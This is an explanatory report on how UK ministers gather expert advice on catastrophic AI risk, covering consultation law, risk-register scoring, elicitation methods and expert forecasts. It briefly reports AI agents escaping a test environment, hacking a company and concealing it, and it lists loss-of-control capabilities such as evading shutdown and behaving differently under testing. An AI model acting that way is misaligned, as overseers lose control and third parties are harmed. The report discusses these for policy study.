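# How the UK government consults experts on catastrophic AI risk

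## How expert advice reaches British ministers

Since 2023 British governments have repeatedly asked experts how dangerous the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) could become, and whether the law should constrain the companies that build it. Ministers have consulted outside experts and hired specialists of their own. Britain still has no law aimed at the most powerful models. The Labour Party promised one in its 2024 election manifesto. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government had not introduced it by October 2026.

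People in Britain worried about AI catastrophes before the government began consulting experts on them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) dates this concern to around 2012, when the London company DeepMind began to produce impressive results. For the next decade Parliament and the regulators focused mostly on bias and discrimination, and a House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within about a year the government had founded the body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the state, and hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

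### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. The UK government chose the term for the Bletchley summit. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* applied the term to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the models it covers change over time. In October 2023 they were mainly very large transformer neural networks, according to the government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The best models of that month would not qualify now, so experts who answer the same question about frontier AI in 2023 and in 2026 are judging different models. The government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* also included some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities in the summit's scope.

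Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass casualties, the collapse of essential services or a permanent loss of human control. Ministers ask mainly about three ways it could happen:

- **Biological or chemical misuse.** Someone could use a model to help make a weapon, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from international experts that AI skill at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise this takes.
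- **Cyber attack.** Attackers could use AI to break into the systems that run essential services, and the National Cyber Security Centre wants Britain ready for such an attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).
- **Loss of control.** AI systems could act outside anyone's control in a way that people cannot readily reverse; a small and recoverable foretaste came in summer 2026, when, as Rough recounts, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment, hacked the company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal it.

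### Why the subject is hard to consult on

No AI catastrophe has happened, so the government cannot estimate the probability of one from past frequency, as it can with river floods. Experts have to reason from theory, laboratory tests, smaller incidents and analogies with other technologies. It is also hard to tell whose judgement to trust, because no expert has a track record of forecasting such an event.

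The technology they are judging also keeps changing. In late November 2026 AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer "in recent months". Whitehall's guidance gives a department twelve weeks to reply to a consultation after it closes, so answers can be out of date before anyone has finished reading them.

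Much of the best evidence is held by companies. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes how AISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee it access to new models before release or notice of incidents. Most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. To find out what the newest system can do, ministers may have to ask its developer, which has a commercial interest in selling it.

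The UK government acknowledged in its 2023 discussion paper that some experts thought some of the risks from AI were overstated. Three years later, Rough still found disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. If two specialists disagree about whether a danger exists at all, averaging their probabilities gives a figure that neither of them believes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls the choice ministers face the "evidence dilemma". They may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but harm may occur first if they wait for conclusive data.

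### The channels

Advice on these questions reaches ministers in seven main ways.

| Channel | Who starts it | Who may answer | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | A department with proposals to test | Anyone, by a deadline | The proposals and the government's response, though not necessarily every submission |
| Call for evidence | A department or a select committee, before proposals exist | Anyone | Committees publish written evidence; departments may publish a summary |
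| Advisory board | A department or other public body | Members whom it appoints | For scientific committees, normally minutes and final advice |
| Government Chief Scientific Adviser | The adviser, or a minister with a question | Experts whom the adviser's office approaches | Some papers, at the government's discretion |
| In-house specialists | Ministers, or the specialists themselves | Government staff | Whatever the government releases |
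| Select committee | A cross-party group of MPs, peers or both | Anyone in writing; invited witnesses in person | Evidence and a report |
| Private meeting | Either side | Whoever gets the invitation | Often little beyond the fact of the meeting |

Advice channels that are open to anyone do not guarantee influence, and those open to only a few people are often faster. On Saturday 28 November 2026, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them, and what governments should do. Two days later, the Prime Minister's Office published his questions and the conclusion he drew, but not their answers, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

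In-house advice can stay just as private. The government published the four-page letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated 29 November, on its website the next day because Burnham had asked it to. A Prime Minister who disliked the contents could have kept the letter private.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Its civil servants do the work, but they can draw on outside experts and may publish the result under a disclaimer. The 2023 paper on future risks is marked "Not a statement of government policy" near the top. The disclaimer probably makes it easier to publish an alarming possibility, since no minister has to defend it.

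Select committees are the only formal channel for expert advice that ministers do not set up or shut down. They can recommend laws but not make them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has eleven MPs from three parties, published a report in November 2026 and, without a government commission, issued a call for evidence on a global AI safety convention alongside it.

### When a court will intervene

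The rules that courts enforce on consultation owe their form to a quarrel over school closures. In the 1980s the education authority in the London borough of Brent proposed to close four schools and merge them with others. Most parents received a brief document, with very little in it about costs, on 4 or 5 June, and had to reply by 15 June. In the case that followed, known as *Gunning* (1985), the barrister Stephen Sedley argued that a consultation is worth having only if it meets four conditions:

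1. The authority consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It gives enough reasons for them to allow an intelligent response.
3. It allows adequate time for people to consider and respond.
4. It takes the responses conscientiously into account when it decides.

The judge called Brent's consultation "woefully deficient". Higher courts, including the Supreme Court in 2014, later adopted Sedley's conditions, now known as the Gunning principles. If a consultation breaches them, a court can strike down the decision that followed.

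The Gunning principles also apply narrowly, as the Court of Appeal showed in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023). English common law contains no general duty to consult. A duty arises if a statute imposes one, if a promise or a consistent past practice has led people to expect consultation, or if failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. *Eveleigh* concerned a government survey of disabled people that preceded a National Disability Strategy. The High Court had treated the survey as a consultation, found it inadequate and declared the strategy unlawful. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, holding that the Gunning principles presuppose a specific decision likely to affect a particular person or defined group directly, and a proposal firm enough for officials to explain. Officials who are gathering views to shape a future plan do not yet have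 such a proposal. It made no difference that the civil servants had repeatedly used the word "consultation", because the test depends on the substance of the exercise.

On this reasoning, the principles don't apply to a call for evidence about catastrophic AI risk. They may well not apply to a published document that suggests broad aims for AI regulation either, since the judges doubted that they could apply to very abstract policy commitments. A firm plan to make a handful of identifiable developers submit their models for testing would be much more like the Brent schools case. This has the slightly perverse result that ministers have more freedom in handling the replies when they ask the public a vaguer question.

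*Eveleigh* left open whether a voluntary consultation must follow the same rules as a compulsory one, which matters here because ministers have often consulted on AI by choice. Two judges commented on the point without having to decide it. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing found it difficult to see why the Gunning principles, or something equivalent, should not apply where a public body chooses to consult on the right sort of decision. Lord Justice Bean thought it "far from obvious" that the rules should be the same.

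Two years later, in *The National Council for Civil Liberties, R (on the application of)* (2025), the court considered private conversations between the Home Office and policing bodies about proposed regulations. The claimant, the campaign group better known as Liberty, argued that fairness extends to the choice of whom to consult. The lower court agreed, but the Court of Appeal found, according to the legal news service Mondaq, that the talks were ordinary operational engagement of the kind policymaking always involves, not a formal consultation. *Seeking views on "sufficiently crystallised" proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements* (2025), a note from the Administrative Court Blog, explains that even talks about a well-developed proposal do not necessarily trigger the Gunning principles. So a minister could probably show the outline of an AI bill to three developers, and not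 to their critics, without breaching the principles.

### Guidance that no court enforces

The government has also written its own rules for public consultations. The Cabinet Office's *Consultation principles* (2012) reached their present form in March 2018. Much of the current version, *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018), overlaps with the case law. Departments should consult at a formative stage, supply enough information, and ask nothing on which they already have a final view. They should state how many responses they received and explain how these informed the policy, and they should reply within twelve weeks or say why they cannot. The consultation itself has no minimum length and need only be "proportionate". The principles have no legal force, as the document's last sentence states.

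No one in the centre of government appears to police departments' consultations. When an MP asked how the Cabinet Office monitored departments' performance, it replied that it gives advice on request and that each department is legally responsible for its own consultations (*Question to the Cabinet Office*, Parallel Parliament). When a peer asked what guidance ministers receive on keeping an open mind, the Cabinet Office replied that there is "no firm guidance on this matter" (another *Question to the Cabinet Office*, Parallel Parliament).

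Scientific advice is covered by a separate set of documents. The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) say that independent advisers should be free from political interference and free to make their advice public even when it conflicts with policy. The government should publish the advice unless there is an overriding reason not to, and should explain any decision that goes against it. A minister inclined to reject a scientific committee's advice should normally meet the chair before making the final decision. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), members declare their interests and withdraw from discussions where they have a conflict. Chairs make sure that unorthodox views are heard. Committees report how uncertain they are, and when members cannot agree, they record the majority and minority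 positions with the reasons for each.

That last provision is valuable because experts disagree sharply about AI catastrophe. A reader of the minutes could see what the members disagreed about, though usually not who held which view. But the code is guidance, which committees should follow "where possible", and it helps only if a department has set up a committee. The principles also list national security among the reasons for withholding advice, and much of the evidence on AI-assisted weapons will qualify.

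The larger gap is in who these documents cover. The UK government's principles exclude employed advisers, departmental chief scientific advisers and other civil servants because other codes of conduct apply to them. As a result, neither the principles nor the committee code covers advice from AISI's staff or the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. A looser set of guidelines on scientific advice in policymaking applies to both in-house and outside experts. Its recommendations, as summarised in the UK government's *Good practice guidelines for science advisory committees*, include drawing on a wide range of sources under uncertainty, publishing evidence early and explaining decisions that depart from advice. An expert could not enforce these guidelines in court either. A chief executive who describes the company's own models in a private meeting is hardly an independent adviser, so the rules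 on scientific advice barely apply there, and after the Liberty case the Gunning principles may not apply at all.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Suppose every expert agreed that releasing a certain kind of model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. That averages 100 deaths a year, fewer than die on British roads. One minister might accept the risk on those grounds. Another might refuse it because a single disaster on that scale could break institutions in a way that scattered accidents do not. Both would have to weigh the risk against the benefits, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, using OECD estimates, puts at up to £38 billion of extra output a year for AI as a whole. A virologist can help estimate the chance of the attack, but that expertise doesn't settle how large a chance is worth taking for the sake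 of growth, or who should bear it.

The guidance on scientific advice follows this division. Under the 2010 principles, advisers accept that science is only part of what an elected government must consider. Under the committee code, advisers who offer several options should show which ones reflect different readings of the evidence and which reflect social, ethical or economic considerations. The code generally leaves consultation on policy options to the department. The MPs on the business committee likewise conclude that, for frontier AI, the government should decide what risks society should accept and be accountable to Parliament for those decisions.

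The government has made no general decision about how much risk is acceptable. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, the first of which is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Without a threshold, experts start to take on decisions that belong to politicians. AISI told Burnham that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be "adequate" for substantially more capable systems. Much of this finding is technical, but "adequate" implies a standard. A tester can measure how often a safeguard fails, but whether one failure in a thousand attempts is tolerable depends on how much harm a failure could do and what the country would give up to avoid it. Until ministers set a threshold, the people who test the models must either choose one themselves or leave "adequate" undefined.

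## The national risk assessment: turning expert judgement into scores

The British government keeps a scored list of the emergencies that could do the country most harm. The full version, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. The public version is the National Risk Register, most recently the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). Pandemics, floods, power failures and terrorist attacks each get one score for likelihood and another for impact. This puts very different dangers on one scale, and departments use the scores to decide what to prepare for. The register contains no estimate of catastrophic AI risk, because the government classes AI as a different kind of risk.

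### How a risk gets its score

Every risk has an owner, the lead government department, which has day-to-day responsibility for the subject (Cabinet Office, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, 2026). An internal guide to an earlier version of the assessment, part of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published, shows most clearly what the owner has to do.

To add a risk to the list, a department first had to show a credible possibility that the event would happen within two years. In general that meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year. For an attack, the department could instead produce credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability, and that Britain was vulnerable. A cross-government steering group then considered whether the scenario had consequences that no other entry covered. Proposals that fell short went onto a list of risks "under review".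 A proposal could fall short because there was too little evidence to assess the risk, and such evidence is hard to find for an event that has never happened.

The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe version of the risk that is still plausible. Using the same kind of scenario for every risk stops officials from comparing a mild flood with a terrible heatwave. For a future pandemic, the current scenario is an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half the population.

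Officials in the department that owns the risk then score it. They may consult their chief scientific adviser, the intelligence agencies, industry and academics, but the department is responsible for the scores. Under the earlier guide, they used a spreadsheet to score indicators such as deaths, evacuations and loss of water supply from zero to five. A Cabinet Office tool combined these into one impact score. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists seven dimensions of harm: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The final impact score runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).

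Likelihood scores also run from 1 to 5. A chance below 0.2% scores 1, from 0.2% to 1% scores 2, from 1% to 5% scores 3, from 5% to 25% scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. Each boundary is five times the one before it. The percentage is the chance of the scenario occurring in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but in the next two years for malicious risks such as cyber attacks, because those threats change faster.

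Outside experts contribute mainly at the next stage, when panels challenge the department's work. The earlier guide named ten expert groups, on subjects including cyber security, economics, behavioural science and chemical and biological weapons, but none was devoted to AI. Each panel now has an independent chair and members from government, industry, charities, local bodies and universities. The government presents these panels as a check on groupthink. In its account of the method, it mentions no formula for combining the probabilities of experts who disagree.

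Under the earlier guide, the risks that scored worst on likelihood and impact combined were likely to need their own plans, while generic plans could cover many of the others. The Cabinet Office also draws common planning assumptions from the scenarios and tests the government's readiness against them. In 2026 a dedicated team, with support from GO-Science, tried for the first time to identify gaps in that test, which covers 23 response capabilities.

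### AI as a "chronic" risk

In the 2026 register, AI mostly appears as something that makes other emergencies more likely or more severe. For example, the UK government says that AI can automate and speed up cyber attacks, and that it puts them within reach of less skilled attackers. The government added seven risks to the register in July. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) linked several of them, including cyber attacks on water infrastructure and police systems, to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI.

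The government assesses AI as a danger in its own right in a separate exercise. It distinguishes acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response, from chronic risks, which erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. It stopped putting chronic risks in the register in 2023, when the Cabinet Office explained that they needed their own process. That process produced the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which the Cabinet Office developed with GO-Science. Its 26 risks, grouped into seven themes, include AI, climate change and reliance on global supply chains.

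Whether a risk is labelled acute or chronic affects what officials must do. The owner of an acute risk must choose one scenario and assign it to a likelihood band, and others can challenge those choices. The government assesses chronic risks by a different method, outside the register's matrix of likelihood and impact. Chronic risks, including AI, influence emergency planning indirectly, because departments that own acute risks must show how chronic risks make those emergencies worse.

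"Chronic" is a reasonable description of what AI may do to jobs or to trust in the news, but an odd one for an engineered epidemic or a sudden attack on the power grid. The best defence of this classification is that the register already has entries for biological and cyber attacks, and that hospitals would need much the same beds and drugs whether or not a model had helped to design the pathogen. Officials can raise the likelihood scores for those entries as models improve. This defence is much weaker for loss of control, because planners may not be able to rely on two assumptions they can make about an ordinary cyber attack: that there is an attacker to deter or arrest, and that defenders will eventually get their systems back.

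An MP asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk. He also pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include loss of control. None of the new entries the government described in July was a loss-of-control scenario. The classified assessment may cover more, since the government leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version. By October officials were also working on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

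### What Covid-19 exposed

The 2017 register had two entries that might have covered Covid-19. One was pandemic influenza, with up to half the population ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths. The other was emerging infectious disease, which included new coronaviruses and had a worst case of several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. By 18 November 2021 the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths with Covid-19 listed as a cause.

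These figures come from *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), by a House of Lords committee that heard 85 witnesses and took evidence on AI as one of its case studies. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment, told the committee that there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic meant influenza. Another witness, Piers Millett, said senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea of a disease killing millions. So experts and officials had considered pandemics but agreed on the wrong one, and their agreement had a great deal of influence because the procedure scores a single scenario.

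The committee had seen a restricted version of the classified assessment and was scathing about it. The peers thought it was biased against unlikely but very severe risks, and that it failed to account for long-term risks or for one failure setting off others. They warned that scoring likelihood and impact could create false confidence about which risks deserved priority. They also thought the government kept far too much secret, so that local authorities, businesses and charities struggled to get the information they needed to prepare.

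In January 2021, the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 assessment. The Academy developed 17 case studies of how other organisations handle risk, including Shell's long-range scenarios and National Grid's forecasts of energy demand. The resulting report, *Building resilience*, recommends putting more emphasis on impact and preparedness and less on likelihood, considering several scenarios for a risk instead of one, and reviewing each risk as often as changes in technology and society require. The last change would be very useful for assessing AI risks, since the national assessment then followed a two-year cycle.

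The Royal Academy of Engineering made 13 recommendations, and the Cabinet Office adopted many of them in its next assessment, according to the Academy's *Academy comments on government response to Covid inquiry module*. Officials now look five years ahead for non-malicious risks, update entries on a rolling basis and publish more of their findings. The pandemic scenarios cover all five routes by which a disease can spread, and the chronic risks analysis partly addresses the complaint about long-term dangers. But the register still scores one reasonable worst case for each risk. The Cabinet Office is considering multiple scenarios in a review of the method and will apply the results from 2027.

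The bias against unlikely disasters is harder to remove. Every chance below 0.2% gets the same likelihood score, so a 1 in 600 chance of catastrophe scores the same as a 1 in 50,000 chance, although expected deaths would be about 80 times higher.

### Asking experts for numbers

A panel can approve a department's score without anyone finding out what score each member would have chosen. In face-to-face discussion, junior members also defer to senior ones, and people tend to move towards the first figure mentioned. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures that researchers have developed to reduce these effects.

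The oldest of these methods is Delphi, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. An organiser then sends them a summary of the group's answers and reasons, without names, and they revise their answers over several rounds. In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the final ones from 167 to 360. The answers converged impressively, but that doesn't make them accurate. Some people move towards the middle because they have learned something, and others because they are tired of defending an outlying answer.

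The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private estimates but lets the experts talk to one another. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. Each expert researches the question alone and gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and then a best estimate. The experts then see one another's figures without names and discuss them with a facilitator, who doesn't push for consensus. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence that some members lacked and catch differences in how people read the question. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these, usually by averaging them.

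Both methods normally give each expert an equal say. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, thought that experts' influence should depend on how well they perform, and set out a way to do this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). In his classical model, the organiser mixes the real questions with test questions from the same field, to which the organiser knows the true answers or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives the three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into the four intervals in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

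An expert's weight before scaling is

*w* = *C* × *K* if *C* ≥ α, and 0 otherwise,

where *C* measures accuracy, *K* measures how informative the expert's ranges are, and α is a minimum standard of accuracy. The organiser divides each weight by the total so that they add up to one. The accuracy score is

*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)).

Here *N* is the number of test questions, *s*ᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share that should have fallen there. The random variable χ²₃ has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. *C* is roughly the probability that an expert who judged uncertainty perfectly would do at least this badly by chance.

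Suppose there are 20 test questions. For one expert, the four intervals contain 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true answers, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1, so *C* is about 0.83. For a second expert, the counts are 3, 7, 7 and 3. Six answers fall outside this expert's ranges instead of the ideal two, so *C* is only about 0.10. Even if the second expert's narrower ranges are twice as informative, the first expert gets about four times the weight.

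British officials have long experience of this method. When a volcano on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, began erupting in 1995, the scientists advising the authorities used Cooke's model to estimate the danger. Willy Aspinall, who ran those elicitations, later recommended the approach to other scientific advisers in *A Route to More Tractable Expert Advice* (2010). But volcanologists had an advantage over AI catastrophe researchers because they could write test questions about past eruptions.

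### Five experts and three answers

Once the experts have given their probabilities, someone has to choose how to combine them. For example, a hypothetical panel of five might estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe over the register's time horizon at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.8%, 5% and 20%.

The median is the middle answer, 0.8%. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, or 5.2%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the organiser turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. The result is 0.0126, a probability of about 1.2%.

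| Rule | Combined estimate | Likelihood score in the 2026 register |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.8% | 2 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.2% | 3 |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.2% | 4 |

The same expert judgements would put the catastrophe in different rows depending on how they are combined. The arithmetic mean would place it beside a pandemic, which the register scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, while the median would place it two rows lower.

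Each rule makes sense on some view of why the experts disagree. If each of the five has an equal chance of having the right theory of AI, then the overall chance of catastrophe is 5.2%, and a minister who uses the median ignores most of it. But about three-quarters of that mean comes from the one expert who said 20%. If that answer fell to 10%, the mean would be 3.2% and the score would drop to 3. The median would be the same whether that expert said 10% or 90%. This is useful if the expert is unreliable, but alarming if they are the only one who has seen the newest model. The geometric mean is as sensitive to very low answers as to very high ones, so an expert who says 0.1% instead of 1% lowers the result by about the same factor as one who says 9% instead of 1% raises it.

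Cooke's model uses an arithmetic mean with unequal weights, so the result depends on which experts pass the test. If only the expert who answered 20% fails and the others count equally, the result is 1.55%. If the two experts with the lowest answers fail instead, it is 8.6%. Publishing only the final score would hide these choices, so a department should also publish the rule and the individual answers.

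### What experts say about AI catastrophe

Real experts disagree about as much as the invented ones. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Karger and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. They could earn money for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

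One question asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

Such numbers look small over the register's short horizon. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the AI experts' 12% comes to about 0.8% in any five-year period, which would score 2, and the superforecasters' 2.1% comes to about 0.14%, which would score 1. An even spread is crude, because people who fear an AI catastrophe generally expect the danger to rise as systems become more capable. Even the lower figure is equivalent to about 1 in 3,600 a year, far above the 1 in 100,000 that the earlier government guide required for entry, so on these estimates low likelihood alone would not have kept AI catastrophe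 off the list.

The largest survey of researchers is Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences answered questions in late 2023. Respondents asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, so the choice of average matters here as it did for the five invented experts. The wording of the question also mattered. Another group, asked about extinction or disempowerment specifically through human inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%, although this is only one way the outcome could happen. People who reason carefully about a familiar quantity don't usually rate a part as twice as likely as the whole, so these numbers should be read as rough expressions of concern.

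More recent work has asked narrower questions. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, about epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the annual chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do this before 2030, but tests in April 2025 suggested that a model already had. The register scores the likelihood of attacks over two years, and on that scale the increase would move such an epidemic from a 2 to a 3, though the experts were judging the risk for the whole world and not just Britain. They also thought that stronger safeguards could bring the risk most of the way back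 down. An estimate like this is more useful to a minister than a probability of extinction, because it connects a measurable ability to a particular harm and to something the government could do about it.

*Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the arguments concerning catastrophic AI risk. More than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This idea is central to the case for worrying about loss of control, so someone can be an expert in AI without being an expert in its catastrophic risks.

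The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it plans to question every month for three years. The first results, in November 2025, drew on 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, and dealt mainly with how fast AI would advance and spread. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance to the most rapid of three scenarios for 2030, in which AI outperforms any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Regular questioning suits AI better than a single survey because it can show whether experts change their minds when a new model appears.

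### Why discussion changed so few minds

The teams in the 2022 tournament had months to argue and could earn money by persuading one another, but the gap between experts and superforecasters hardly closed. The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a smaller, more intensive exercise lasting eight weeks (Rosenberg et al., 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Neither group moved substantially towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

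Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because participants could describe the other side's arguments well. The two sides also didn't disagree much about the next few years. The researchers asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent tester would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap.

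The groups differed mostly in how they reasoned about unprecedented events. The sceptics started from the observation that humanity rarely suffers catastrophes and the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted strong evidence before moving far from that view. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments about what very capable systems would do. A new fact about this year's models can fit either outlook. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics' median probability of a severely bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or a major fall in population, was 30%, against 40% for the worried group. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which experts have to judge when they score likelihood over five years.

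Cooke's approach would be to listen to whoever forecasts better, but short-term test questions would only identify good forecasters of AI progress, not which of them to trust about catastrophe. The institute checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters and AI experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, to a system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July that year. People's accuracy on the short-term questions bore no clear relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

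### No known British estimate

No UK public body is known to have used Delphi, the IDEA protocol or Cooke's model to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, though one may have done so in classified work. The government has used structured expert judgement on other long-term dangers. For example, the Cabinet Office reports that such judgement helped inform a recent assessment of how the collapse of ecosystems abroad could threaten British security.

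On AI, ministers have relied on other kinds of evidence. In February 2026, an MP asked how adequate the risk modelling for frontier AI was. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to the work of AISI in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). GO-Science has interviewed experts and built scenarios from what they said.

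## The Government Office for Science: interviews and scenarios, 2023 and 2026

From April to September 2023, GO-Science asked experts what frontier AI might become able to do, what risks it could pose and which uncertainties mattered most. This work produced *Future risks of frontier AI*, published in October for the Bletchley summit. The civil servants thanked more than 50 experts for contributing, "often with unreasonable deadlines". Over 70 people contributed across that report and the longer one that followed, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), though that figure includes people from government departments.

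The experts gave advice, took part in workshops and commented on drafts, and GO-Science combined their input with desk research. It did not publish a list of questions, the individual answers or a rule for weighing them. *Future risks of frontier AI* describes how opinion was divided mainly with words such as "many", "several" and "some". It reports that, on balance, the experts did not expect open-source models to catch up with the leading laboratories. Their estimates ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks. The paper also warns that many of those who thought AGI imminent had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally couldn't examine the models' inner workings.

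This method lets one person's good argument count for more than ten people's poor ones, but outsiders cannot check the synthesis. For example, "many" could fairly describe a view held by 20 of the 50 experts or by 45.

### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

GO-Science concluded in *Future risks of frontier AI* that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned, misused or poorly controlled. It added that many experts considered this highly unlikely. It used "existential threat" to mean a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. A misaligned system is roughly one that can pursue its objective in ways its developers did not intend.

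The first half describes the evidence and the second describes what people believe, so they are compatible. Neither contains a number or a date. At the end of the paper, GO-Science printed the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, on which "highly unlikely" means 10–20%. It never said it was using the phrase that way, and it probably wasn't, because elsewhere it described the same view as one of "very low likelihood". But a minister who applied the yardstick and assumed a five-year horizon would put the collapse of society in the same likelihood band as a pandemic.

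Taken alone, the first half of this sentence justifies very little, since there are a great many disasters that nobody can rule out and no government can spend heavily on all of them. A minister could accurately quote the first half in Parliament to support a law, or the second half to oppose one. The finding is a reason not to dismiss the danger, and perhaps to pay some people to watch for it.

According to *Future risks of frontier AI*, an AI model could pose an existential threat only if it gained some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or finance, and could defeat attempts to stop it. That might happen if the model pursued a harmful goal and avoided being switched off. It might also happen without a harmful goal, if one company's model came to run many key systems and then failed, or if people became irreversibly dependent on systems they didn't understand.

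The experts disagreed about when dangerous capabilities would arrive, but there was some agreement on which ones to worry about. These included autonomy, self-improvement, cooperation with other AI systems, the ability to evade shutdown, and enough situational awareness for a model to behave differently in testing than in use. Officials can turn that list into tests, and a worrying result would be a reason to act even if experts never agreed on a probability. But in 2023 there was no agreed way to measure any of these capabilities.

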